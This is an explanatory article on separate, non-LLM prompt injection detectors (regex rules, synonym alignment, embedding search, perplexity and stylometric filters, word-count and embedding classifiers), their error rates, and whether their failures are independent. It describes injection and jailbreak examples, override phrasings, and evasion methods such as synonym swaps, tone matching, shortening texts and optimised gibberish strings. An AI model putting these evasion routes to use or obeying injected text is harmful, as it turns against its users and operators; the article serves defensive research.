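# Detecting prompt injection with separate, non-LLM detectors, and whether their failures are independent

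## What is being detected, and what counts as a separate detector

A large language model (LLM) receives the operator's instructions, the user's message and any documents or web pages the application fetches as one sequence of text. Nothing in the format forces the model to treat one part as instructions and another as data. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. Many operators therefore place a program called a detector in front of the model to examine incoming text and flag what looks like an attack. The LLM behind the detector is the protected model.

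### Injections, jailbreaks and harmful requests

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, divides the model's input into a system prompt written by the operator, a user message, and data such as retrieved documents, tool outputs and stored memories. The model should follow the system prompt and the user message, and treat the data only as content. A direct injection places the attacker's text in the user message, while an indirect injection places it in the data, so in the indirect case the attacker is usually a third party and the user may be the victim.

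*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of indirect injection, direct injection and jailbreaking. In the indirect injection example, an assistant is summarising customer emails, and one email contains an instruction to send all the customer data to an outside address. In the direct injection example, a customer tells a customer service agent to disregard its operator's rule against revealing the company's pricing algorithm and to explain the algorithm. In the jailbreak example, a logged-in researcher asks a biology agent how to turn a pathogen into a weapon. The pricing request would be acceptable from an internal auditor, but the weapon request is off limits whoever makes it.

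A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to do what its safety training or policy forbids. Damianakis and Psounis define jailbreaks by their goal and target, and injections by their mechanism, which is overriding someone's trusted instructions. The two categories can overlap, but neither includes all of the other. An injection may ask for something harmless, and Damianakis and Psounis give examples such as text that makes a translation tool write code or a support bot recommend a competitor. A plainly worded request for help with a crime, sent to a model with no system prompt, shows malicious intent but contains no injection, because there are no instructions for it to override.

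A detector that is good at one job may be useless at another. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, ran three new injection detectors on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, and reported that the benchmark was unrelated to what all three detect. Conversely, *AgentWatcher* (2026) notes that general-purpose guardrails mostly look for harmful or unsafe content rather than injection.

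Usage in the field is looser than these definitions. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls any attack by the system's primary user a "direct prompting attack", and treats direct injection and jailbreaking as kinds of it. Microsoft's commercial detector, Prompt Shields, has a "user prompt attacks" category that covers attempts to bypass either system instructions or safety training, so an operator cannot tell from a flag in that category which of the two occurred. The programmer Willison (2024) complained about people who say "injection" when they mean jailbreaking, but products and training data still mix the two.

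A recipe on a web page contains instructions, such as an oven temperature, and an agent helping someone cook should follow them. Siu and colleagues argue that an instruction inside external data is necessary for an indirect injection but not sufficient. It becomes an attack when it comes from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The same sentence ordering the deletion of a file can be routine cleanup in one session and sabotage in another. A detector that receives only the text cannot tell these cases apart, whatever its architecture, so even two very different text-only detectors will share this limit. Among the detectors compared in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors for agents, only Sheltron can also take the user's request as input.

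### Where a detector sits and what it returns

A detector can screen the user's message, a retrieved document before it enters the model's context, or a tool result before the agent reads it. Microsoft's product scans user input for user prompt attacks, and scans both user input and tool responses for attacks hidden in documents.

The processing is much the same at each point. Trained detectors accept only a limited length of text (512 to 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, for those in *Passing the Test You Trained On*), so the software cuts long documents into segments. The detector gives each segment a score, often readable as an estimated probability of attack, and flags any text that scores above a threshold chosen by the operator. The application then blocks the text, removes it, logs it or asks a person. The operator also partly decides what goes into the score. For example, the first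 version of Meta's Prompt Guard gives separate probabilities for injections and jailbreaks, and the re-evaluation followed Meta in adding them together. Some rule-based detectors don't use a score. The one in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, flags a prompt as soon as any of its patterns matches.

An attack succeeds only if the injection gets past the detector and the model behind it then follows the injected instructions. *PIDS-Bench* measures evasion of the detector and explicitly does not measure whether the model then complies. *BASIS* (2026) makes the related point that most detectors aim to recognise injections and do not estimate whether the protected model would follow them. Many injections fail on their own. In the corpus that Damianakis and Psounis assembled, only about 2% of the distinct submissions from two public attack competitions had achieved their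 objective. A detector's miss rate can therefore overstate or understate the resulting harm, depending on how many of the missed injections would have worked.

### Measuring errors

The miss rate is the share of attacks that a detector lets through. Many papers report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Neither number means much without the other, since a detector that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. For example, *Passing the Test You Trained On* left out two published detectors because they flagged every harmless passage from software README files.

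Raising the detection threshold can reduce false alarms, but it can also cause the detector to miss more attacks. Suppose a detector scores two attacks at 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless texts at 0.7 and 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches both attacks but wrongly flags one harmless text. At 0.8, it raises no false alarms but misses one attack.

The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text, with ties counted as half:

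AUROC = P(score of attack > score of harmless text) + ½ P(equal scores)

In the example, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

But an operator has to run the detector at one threshold, usually one that produces very few false alarms. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) argues that a detector needs an extremely low false positive rate to be useful and that many existing detectors fall short. The rarer real attacks are, the lower that rate has to be. Results at a fixed false positive rate are therefore more informative than an AUROC alone. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports that a widely used text classifier from the security company ProtectAI caught 62.5% of plain injections when its threshold was set for 5% false positives.

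### Which detectors are separate, and which are LLMs

A detector is separate if it uses none of the protected model's weights, activations (internal states) or outputs. A separate detector can itself be an LLM, so being separate and being non-LLM are different properties.

| Kind of detector | What it works on | Uses the protected model? | Generates text? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, similarity searches, statistical tests | Patterns, distances or statistics of the text | No | No | Subject |
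| Classical classifiers | Counts of words or characters | No | No | Subject |
| Encoder classifiers | The text, through a small pretrained transformer | No | No | Subject |
| Guard models | The text, placed in a prompt | No | Yes | Contrast |
| Activation probes | Internal states of the protected model | Yes | No | Contrast |

Rules and classical classifiers are clearly non-LLM. *PIDS-Bench* includes both, a set of keyword patterns and a logistic regression on weighted word counts.

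An encoder classifier is a language model in a broad sense, because it is built from a small transformer, such as DeBERTa, pretrained on a large body of text. A developer then fine-tunes the transformer on labelled examples to output a number for each of a few labels. It cannot write a reply and is not trained to carry out requests. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is an encoder classifier with versions of 22 and 86 million parameters, far smaller than the models that such detectors usually protect. "Non-LLM" here means that a detector does not generate text or follow instructions, so encoder classifiers qualify. They still depend on language-model pretraining, which they may share with other detectors.

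A guard model is a generative model fine-tuned to judge whether prompts or responses are safe. One example is Llama Guard 3, whose smallest version has about a billion parameters. A guard model is separate from the protected model but is still an LLM, and NIST warns that the failures of LLM-based detectors may be correlated with those of the models they monitor. Product names do not reliably indicate the type of detector. For example, LLM Guard, the toolkit that *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses as its external safeguard, detects injections with an encoder classifier.

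An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal states while the model processes the prompt. It may be as simple as a logistic regression, but it is not separate from the protected model. The defender needs white-box access to that model, which *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) assumes in its study of such signals, so probes can't be used on models available only through an API. Detectors that read the model's attention patterns are not separate either, nor is a test that plants a secret key in the prompt and checks whether the protected model still repeats it.

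Some detectors are borderline cases. Some recent ones are built on Qwen3, a family of generative models, but output only a label, so they behave like encoder classifiers while retaining an LLM's pretraining. Statistical tests that measure how improbable a text is also need a language model to supply the probabilities, and they count as separate only if that model is not the one being protected.

### The argument for separate detectors

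The case for a separate, non-LLM detector rests on three premises, and they are not equally secure.

The first is that a classifier which follows no instructions cannot be talked out of its task. The worry behind it is old by the standards of the field. Willison (2022), in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, described an attack by Marco Bueno that contained two messages, one telling the main model what to do and one telling the injection detector to report that nothing had happened. A detector that is itself an instruction-following model might comply. To an encoder classifier or a keyword rule, the second message is only more text to score, and may even count as evidence of an attack. The premise seems right as far as it goes. But it closes only one route, because the attacker still controls the text from which the detector computes its score, and can look for wording that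 lowers the score without persuading anything. (Willison also objected to any filter that works only most of the time, which applies to classifiers of every kind.)

The second premise is that a different model has different weaknesses. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* gives this limited support. Its attack optimised a string of added text to lower the score of an activation probe on Qwen3-4B while keeping the model compliant. The probe's recall fell from 100% to 47.5%, while that of ProtectAI's separate text classifier fell only from 62.5% to 60% on the same string. The attack was not optimised against the classifier, so the result shows that text built to evade one detector need not evade another, but not whether an attack aimed at both would succeed. NIST reports an opposite pattern in image recognition, where a single perturbation can mislead networks of several architectures,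 which suggests that models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries. Most of the argument depends on how far the second premise holds for text detectors, which is an empirical question.

The third premise, that an attacker must defeat both the detector and the protected model at once, follows from these two. Munirathinam claims a version of it for stacks of detectors, that several mechanistically independent signals are strictly harder to evade than a stronger version of one. Let *W* be the set of texts that would hijack the protected model and *E* the set of texts that the detector lets through. The attacker needs a text in both sets, *W* ∩ *E*. This overlap is never larger than *W*. But if every text in *W* is also in *E*, the detector adds nothing, and if the overlap is small, an attacker who can search needs to find only one text in it. So the third premise is true in a weak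 form, and its practical value depends on how much the sets overlap and how well the attacker can search.

### Four kinds of attacker

The attacker with a fixed list sends prompts that were collected from forums or public datasets and written without regard to the detector. An ordinary benchmark simulates this attacker, so its miss rate is weak evidence of how often the detector would miss a more determined attacker's prompts.

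A transfer attacker cannot inspect or query the detector in use, so they build attacks against a surrogate, a stand-in model they control, and then send those attacks unchanged to the detector. NIST describes this method for both classifiers and generative models, and notes that openly available models make convenient surrogates for closed ones. The method's success depends on the two models being similar, and the second premise is that they are not.

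The query attacker can submit texts to the detector and see its output. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, in which the attacker sees a confidence value and can tell whether each edit helped, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the final label. Hiding the score slows the search but does not stop it, because the attacker can still infer the label from whether a request is blocked.

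A fully informed attacker knows the detector's architecture, weights and threshold, and can compute how each change to a text will move the score. NIST treats this white-box setting as a worst-case test. It is plausible for public detectors, because attackers can download them. *Passing the Test You Trained On* took most of its detectors from the most downloaded ones on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Munirathinam assumes an attacker who has the source code, the thresholds and the published test results, but not the state that a particular deployment accumulates, such as its record of earlier attacks.

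An attacker can also know the detector without knowing the protected model, or the reverse. For example, an attacker may have an exact copy of a public encoder classifier but know almost nothing about the commercial LLM behind it. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, the attacker revises each attack according to how the protected model responds but never receives the detector's scores. Papers call both kinds of attack "adaptive", but only the first targets the detector itself.

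## Rules, similarity searches and statistical tests

The simplest separate detector checks text against a list of phrases that attackers often use. More elaborate detectors loosen the comparison so that paraphrases also match, or look for statistically unusual text instead. Most need no training on labelled attacks, but someone still has to choose the phrases, the stored examples or the threshold.

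### Patterns and signatures

A regular expression describes a set of strings. For example, one expression might match any verb meaning "disregard", followed by up to three other words and then "instructions". The detector checks the incoming text against every expression and raises an alarm when one matches. This takes very little computing time, and the operator can see which expression caused the alarm.

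Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, compared three open-source toolkits on 11,000 prompts that try to extract an application's system prompt, plus 1,000 harmless prompts. They kept only attacks that had worked on their own test application. Two of the toolkits, Vigil and Rebuff, match prompts against known attack wording. Vigil's signatures caught 24.8% of the attacks. Gakh and Bahsi had expected 27.3%, because three of their eleven attack classes openly told the model to disregard its instructions, which the signatures look for. Vigil fell short because some of these prompts used the verb "disobey", which no signature contained. Rebuff scores how closely parts of a prompt match its stored phrases, so it also caught some prompts that replaced letters with digits or symbols. It caught 33% of the attacks with no false positives, but it also missed the prompts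 that used "disobey".

Munirathinam, an independent researcher, ran a broader test on his own open-source detection tool, prompt-shield, using three outside collections of attacks that were not used to write the rules. With every other kind of detector switched off, the rules caught 64.0% of 200 attacks built from the templates of the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark, 55.2% of 5,968 probes from the vulnerability scanner Garak, and 85.2% of 2,108 poisoned tool results from the InjecAgent benchmark.

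Those totals depend heavily on the mix of attacks. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly override earlier instructions and about 99% of attempts to send private data elsewhere. They did far worse on subtle indirect injections, in which the planted instruction reads like an ordinary request. Munirathinam describes a plateau of 35 to 45% for this class and calls it structural, but his figures vary more than that: 40% on the Open-Prompt-Injection templates, 38.8% on InjecAgent, and 12 to 32% on the relevant Garak probes. They also all come from one set of rules, so the exact level is weak evidence about pattern matching in general. Other rule sets face the same problem, though, because an instruction made of ordinary words contains nothing distinctive for a pattern to match.

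The same rules caught 97.8% of a sample of 1,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public email attack challenge, but only 1 of 60 attacks in a public test set from the company deepset. A recall figure for a rule-based detector therefore means little without a description of the attacks. False positive rates also varied. The rules flagged 0.9% of the prompts in NotInject, a set of harmless prompts with attack-like vocabulary, and 11.3% of the harmless tasks in the agent benchmark AgentDojo. For the three outside collections, the only clean inputs were eight prompts, which are too few to estimate a false positive rate reliably.

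### Alignment with a table of synonyms

A rule that looks for one verb misses its synonyms, and extra words between the expected ones can also break the match. Munirathinam's remedy comes from biology, where the Smith-Waterman algorithm finds similar stretches in two DNA or protein sequences despite mutations and insertions. His version compares words. Let *a*ᵢ be word *i* of a stored attack phrase and *b*ⱼ be word *j* of the input. The algorithm fills in a table of scores:

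H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(*a*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ), H(i−1, j) − 1, H(i, j−1) − 1 }

The function *s* gives +3 for identical words, +2 for two words in the same synonym group, and −1 for unrelated words. Skipping a word in either text subtracts 1. The zero lets an alignment start anywhere, and the largest value in the table is the best alignment's score. The detector stores 187 attack phrases and 15 synonym groups, and it flags an input if its normalised score is above 0.6.

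As a harmless example of the calculation, suppose the stored phrase is "send the weekly report", the input is "please forward the whole weekly summary", and the synonym table pairs "send" with "forward" and "report" with "summary".

| Stored phrase | send | the | (gap) | weekly | report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | forward | the | whole | weekly | summary |
| Score | +2 | +3 | −1 | +3 | +2 |

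The total is 9. An exact copy would score 4 × 3 = 12, so the normalised score is 9/12 = 0.75, and the detector flags the input. A regular expression for the exact phrase would not have matched it. If the input is instead "email the weekly write-up", and the table contains neither "email" nor "write-up", the best alignment is "the weekly". It scores 6, or 0.5 after normalisation, so the detector does not flag the input.

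On the deepset data, adding alignment to the rules raised the number of attacks caught from 1 to 14 out of 60, with no false positives among 56 harmless prompts. Munirathinam reports this as a rise in F1 from 0.033 to 0.378. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flagged texts that are attacks, with recall *R*:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision was perfect in both cases, so the low F1 reflects the 46 attacks that still went undetected. However, false positives on NotInject rose from 0.9% to 3.8%. Munirathinam attributes them to broad synonym groups. For example, a request to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration pairs a "reveal" verb with an "instructions" noun, so it resembles an attempt to extract a system prompt.

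The synonym table is public, so an attacker can avoid the words in it. Munirathinam tested this on 20 override attacks, 19 of which the detector originally caught. He replaced every word that appeared in the table with a synonym that did not, and the detector then caught none of the 20. The test measured only detection, so it doesn't show how many of the rewritten prompts would still have worked on a model. But the replacements were ordinary English, and making them took one round of editing with no search or optimisation.

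### Nearest neighbours in an embedding space

A similarity search tries to get beyond word lists altogether. An encoder turns each known attack into an embedding, a vector that represents its content, and the detector stores the results. When a new text arrives, the same encoder converts it into a vector **u**, and the detector compares **u** with each stored vector **v**, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

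cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

Vectors that point in the same direction have a cosine similarity of 1, and perpendicular vectors have a similarity of 0. Gakh and Bahsi describe two tools, Vigil and Rebuff, that use this measure to compare an input with stored attacks. Vigil computes the distance, which is one minus the similarity, and raises an alarm if any stored attack is closer than a threshold. Rebuff retrieves the 20 nearest stored attacks and uses the highest similarity as its score. Both tools can add newly detected attacks to the store, so they can improve without retraining.

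A similarity search may catch a paraphrase that no rule covers, because the paraphrase may still lie close to the original attack in the embedding space, but it may miss an attack based on a new idea if nothing similar is stored. It can only separate texts that the encoder places apart, and a single vector for a long document mostly reflects the document rather than the one sentence an attacker has added. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, add that an attacker can word a prompt to minimise its similarity to known attacks. In a modest comparison, they sent 74 elaborate jailbreaks to each of several small open models. Behind a keyword filter, one model complied with about 42% of them. Behind a similarity search, the larger models still complied with roughly 25 to 30%.

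By default, Vigil raises an overall alarm only when its signatures, its similarity search and its trained classifier all fire. On Gakh and Bahsi's attacks, this rule would have limited Vigil's recall to at most 24.8%, the share that the signatures caught, however well the other two detectors performed.

### Embedding drift

Embeddings can also measure how far a text has moved from a clean version of itself. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, call their method ZEDD and define the drift between a clean text *x* and a suspect text *x′* as

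Drift(x, x′) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(x′))

where *f* is the encoder. They compute this for many pairs of emails, some with an injection in the second email and some with two clean emails. They then fit a mixture of two bell curves to the drift scores and treat the curve with the lower mean as the clean pairs. The provisional threshold lies where the two curves, weighted by their sizes, cross. A further step adjusts it towards two preset targets: at most 3% false positives, and about 50% of all pairs flagged.

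On 51,603 pairs, half with injections, recall ranged from 82% to 95% depending on the encoder. The smallest encoder, a Sentence-BERT model, did worst. The other three were generative models with seven or eight billion parameters, used only for their embeddings. The reported false positive rates range from 1.7% to 5.5%, but they are inconsistent with the other reported figures. With the Mistral encoder, for example, an accuracy of 95.55% and a recall of 94.45% on a balanced test imply a false positive rate of 3.35%, but the paper reports 2.3%.

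Two features of the design matter more than that discrepancy. First, Sekar and colleagues call their method zero-shot in the title, but they fine-tune the encoders on labelled pairs from the same email data, so the term applies only after that training. Second, their test supplies a clean counterpart for every suspect email, which an email assistant would not have for a new message. The target of flagging half the pairs also happens to match the true share of injections in the test, whereas attacks are rare in most real inboxes. They evaluated only emails and ran no adaptive attack, and they acknowledge that attackers may manipulate prompts at the embedding level. Their results show that an injection measurably changes an email's embedding, but they do not establish a working detector.

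### Perplexity

Perplexity filters need no examples of attacks and no clean counterpart. They measure how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text *x* of *t* tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) )

where p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) is the probability the model gives to token *i* after seeing the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, and "This film is bad" has 237. Misspelling the last word of the first sentence as "goodd" raises its perplexity to 1,045, though its meaning stays the same. Perplexity therefore measures how unusual the wording is and not what the text asks for.

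Perplexity scoring works very well against one class of attack. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply when appended to a harmful request. The strings are usually gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated about 1,400 prompts with such strings and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

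Harmless text can also have high perplexity, including computer code, mathematics, languages other than English and very short phrases. Some ordinary prompts in Alon and Kamfonas's data had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. Most of these harmless prompts were short, while the attacks were long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. Training it requires labelled attacks. On test data, it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of 23 jailbreaks written by people, which were fluent prose with perplexity similar to that of ordinary prompts.

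A short burst of gibberish can also have little effect on the perplexity of a long text. If 90 tokens in a 100-token document each have a probability of 0.1 and the other 10, which are consecutive, each have a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity of the whole document is about 20, compared with 10 for a document without the burst. If the detector scores ten-token windows instead, the window containing the burst has a perplexity of 10,000.

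Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both the plain and the windowed perplexity filter. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests without attack strings, so that these requests would be flagged only when a string was added. At most 1% of the GCG attacks passed either filter. The plain filter flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter about 9%. The researchers consider these rates too high for a filter that discards whatever it flags.

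Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker that optimised for low perplexity and jailbreaking together. This attacker could nearly always get past the plain filter, but only 20% of the attacks passed the windowed one, and by then the added string had lost most of its effect on the model. A shorter string of 10 tokens did better, jailbreaking the models 52% of the time and passing the windowed filter 32% of the time. They attribute the filter's resistance partly to the weakness of the text optimisers then available, so it may not hold against later ones.

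Perplexity filters work poorly against fluent attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a perplexity filter on emails that an assistant retrieves, and found that it worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable text. Even some automatic attacks barely change perplexity. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), an attack called BEAST raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 inputs, and perplexity varied so much between inputs that any threshold would have produced many misses or many false alarms.

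Jain and colleagues' filter is not a separate detector because it uses probabilities from the protected model itself. Alon and Kamfonas built theirs on GPT-2, which makes it separate. The probabilities don't have to come from a neural model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) uses an n-gram model, which estimates them from counts of short token sequences.

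### Breaks in style

An indirect injection puts a second author's words into a document, and forensic linguists have long looked for changes of author. Munirathinam's stylometric detector slides a window of 50 tokens along the text in steps of 25. For each window it computes nine features, including average word length, vocabulary richness, and the shares of function words, commands and capital letters. It scales the nine values to sum to 1 and compares neighbouring windows *P* and *Q* by their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

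JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σₖ Pₖ log(Pₖ / Mₖ) + ½ Σₖ Qₖ log(Qₖ / Mₖ), where M = ½(P + Q)

The divergence is zero for identical windows and grows the more they differ. The detector flags a document when the largest divergence exceeds a threshold. It ignores any text shorter than 100 tokens because the features are unstable on such short text.

Munirathinam's first test used 80 synthetic documents, 30 of them with injections, many of which were commands in capital letters amid calm business prose. Rules alone caught 24 injections, while rules and the stylometric detector together caught all 30 with no false positives. But he acknowledges that he built these documents knowing what the detector measured. He then generated 50 more business documents from templates and worded the injections to match the tone of the surrounding text. The stylometric detector caught none of the 30 injections in this second set.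 It also flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents, both wiki pages, where a switch from a bulleted list to prose looks like a change of author.

An attacker can therefore evade this detector by matching the tone of the document or, if they control the entire input, by keeping it short. When Munirathinam cut 20 long attack texts to fewer than 100 tokens, the detector went from catching all 20 to catching none, as its design guarantees.

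### The combined engine

Every method above judges one text at a time, but prompt-shield has an optional feature that tracks each source of inputs. It keeps a moving average, weighted toward recent texts, of how often a source's texts score just below the threshold, and lowers the threshold for that source when the average gets too high. In the one test reported, ten inputs scoring 0.65 passed a threshold of 0.7, but an eleventh scoring 0.63 did not. The same score from a different source still passed. This feature targets query attackers, who probe a detector repeatedly, although an attacker with many accounts could presumably spread the probes among them. The tool also offers the agent fake functions that no legitimate task needs and raises an alarm if the agent calls one. That alarm depends on the protected model's output, so it does not meet the definition of a separate detector.

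Munirathinam tested his claim about independent signals by running the combined engine on two sets of texts. On the first set, the 50 template documents, he switched off the tool's trained classifier and ran only the rules, alignment and stylometry. The engine caught 22 of 30 injections and flagged 2 of 20 clean documents. It caught all 18 injections that tried to steal data, change the model's role or misuse tools, but only 3 of 6 that overrode instructions and 1 of 6 that asked for the system prompt, the two kinds that read most like legitimate requests. The stylometric detector contributed to none of the 22 catches and apparently caused both false alarms, so the engine would have done better on these documents without it.

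The samples are very small. The 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 86% for the engine's recall and about 3% to 30% for its false positive rate.

The second test used the 20 shortened attacks that the stylometric detector could not detect. The full engine, now including the trained classifier, blocked all 20. Without the classifier, it blocked 14 through a mix of rules and alignment. Munirathinam takes this as partial support for combining different mechanisms, and the 14 do show that rules and alignment can catch attacks that stylometry misses. But the classifier alone flagged all 20, so the other detectors added no catches when it was running. The attacks were also adapted only to stylometry, and still contained the kind of wording that the rules, the synonym table and the classifier detect. Munirathinam left testing against an attacker who targets each layer in turn for a later version.

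## Trained classifiers, from word counts to fine-tuned encoders

The classifier that caught all 20 of Munirathinam's shortened attacks learned from labeled examples instead of following hand-written rules. To train such a classifier, a developer collects texts, labels each one as an attack or as harmless, and runs an algorithm to find the numerical settings that best separate the two groups. The trained classifier turns a text into a list of numbers, then turns that list into a score. Classifiers that need little compute differ from those that need a lot mostly in how they produce the list.

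### Word counts

The simplest list of numbers records how often each word of a fixed vocabulary occurs in the text. This throws away word order, so some developers also count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Many then apply TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives rare words more influence:

tfidf(w) = (occurrences of *w* in the text) × log(N / n_w)

Here N is the number of training texts and n_w is the number that contain the word *w*. Per occurrence, a word that is in every training text gets log 1 = 0, while one that is in 1% of them gets log 100, or about 4.6.

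Logistic regression multiplies each number xᵢ by a learned weight wᵢ, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1:

p(attack) = σ(b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose a detector uses plain counts, its constant is −2.1, and a customer of a furniture shop writes "please ignore the assembly instructions".

| Word | please | ignore | the | assembly | instructions |
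|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +0.4 | +2.0 | 0 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

The weights add up to 3.3, and subtracting 2.1 leaves 1.2. Since σ(1.2) is about 0.77, the detector flags this harmless message at a threshold of 0.5. The same five words in any other order would get the same score. If the customer's message also contains "shelf" (weight −0.9) and "screws" (−0.8), the total falls to −0.5 and the score to 0.38, so the detector lets the message through. An attacker can lower a score in the same way by surrounding an instruction with harmless words.

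Training sets the weights by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the detector is confidently wrong:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The label *y* is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless text. After each example, a basic training algorithm changes every weight by −η(p − y)xᵢ, where η is a small step size. If the customer's five-word message is in the training data as a harmless text and η is 0.1, the weight of every word in it falls by about 0.08. The weight of "ignore" falls as much as the weight of "the", and rises again only when the algorithm trains on attacks that contain "ignore". The final weights therefore reflect which words were more common in the developer's attacks than in the harmless texts, so the choice of harmless texts matters as much as the choice of attacks.

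A linear support vector machine (SVM) computes the same kind of weighted sum, f(x) = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, but is trained with a different penalty, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), where *y* is +1 for attacks and −1 for harmless texts. The penalty is zero for training texts far enough on the correct side of the boundary, so they do not affect the fitted model. The sum is not a probability, so developers often calibrate it by fitting a curve that converts sums to probabilities.

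A random forest uses many decision trees in place of a single sum. Each tree sends the text through a series of tests, such as whether the TF-IDF value of a certain word exceeds a limit, and ends with an estimate pₜ(x). The forest's score is the average over its T trees:

p(attack) = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(x)

A tree can treat "ignore" as suspicious only when "instructions" also occurs, which a linear model of single words cannot do.

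### Frozen embeddings and DeFuse

To a word counter, "send" and "forward" are as unrelated as "send" and "shelf". An embedding can place the first two close together, so that what a classifier learns about one carries over to the other. In the frozen version of this approach, an encoder *f* converts the text into a vector, and training adjusts only the classifier on top:

p(attack) = σ(b + **w** · f(x))

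The classifier learns a direction in the embedding space along which attacks and harmless texts differ. It stores no attacks, unlike the similarity searches of Vigil and Rebuff.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of this type called DeFuse. It looks for indirect injections that make the agent act only after a later event, such as the user saying thanks. Existing datasets contained no such attacks, so the researchers generated them by combining sentence patterns, conditions, triggers and goals from fixed lists. They trained DeFuse on 7,844 texts, half generated attacks and half emails from the energy company Enron.

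DeFuse first splits a document into windows of 15 words, each starting 5 words after the previous one. FastText, a method for computing word vectors, gives every word 384 numbers. It builds them partly from the letter sequences inside the word, so even a misspelt word gets a usable vector. DeFuse averages the vectors in each window, and a linear SVM scores the average. A calibration function *c* turns the result into a probability, and the highest window score becomes the score of the document *d*:

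s(d) = maxⱼ c(b + **w** · f(dⱼ))

where dⱼ is the *j*-th window.

Szczepaniak and colleagues chose these parts by testing five embedding methods with four classifiers each on 4,004 held-out documents. With the SVM, the AUROC was 0.9997 for FastText, between 0.9896 and 0.9966 for three larger sentence encoders, and 0.9593 for GloVe, an older set of word vectors. The larger encoders did not improve on FastText, probably because the generated attacks all contain conditional wording that is visible in the words themselves, so a deeper representation of meaning adds little. Szczepaniak and colleagues call DeFuse a surface-form detector, and they have not tested it against an attacker who rewords the condition to evade detection.

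### Short attacks in long documents

The windows keep ordinary text from diluting the injected instruction's score, as they do for perplexity filters. Suppose each word of a 20-word injected instruction adds 1 to the linear score, each ordinary word subtracts 0.2, and the detector averages over the whole text. A 1,000-word document scores −0.176 with the instruction in it and −0.2 without it. Almost any variation in the ordinary words would hide that difference. A 15-word window entirely inside the instruction scores +1. With a step of 5 words, every instruction of at least 19 words contains a complete window wherever it starts. The generated attacks had a median length of roughly 20 words.

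But taking the maximum also gives a harmless document more chances to cause a false alarm. If each of N windows has a false positive rate *p*, and the errors are independent, the rate for the document is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

At *p* = 1%, a 100-word document with 18 windows has a false positive rate of about 17%, and a 2,000-word document with 398 windows has one of 98%. To keep the rate for the longer document at 5%, the operator would have to bring the rate for each window down to 1 − 0.95^(1/398), about 0.013%. Neighbouring windows share ten of their fifteen words, so their errors are not really independent and the formula overstates the problem somewhat. The measured effect is still severe. Szczepaniak and colleagues inserted attacks into emails of different lengths and kept the threshold at 0.5:

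| Words in the document | AUROC | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0000 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 30.6% |
| 500 | 0.9996 | 85.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.9978 | 100% |

DeFuse still ranks attacks above harmless documents of the same length almost perfectly, but a threshold that works for short emails doesn't work for long ones. Tests on government reports show that length is the main cause of the false positives. With the threshold set for 5% false positives on Enron emails, DeFuse flagged 5.5% of harmless reports cut to 100 words and 83.9% of full reports, which had a median length of 6,690 words. Some false positives may also arise because DeFuse was trained on whole emails but scores 15-word windows, and an average over so few words varies more.

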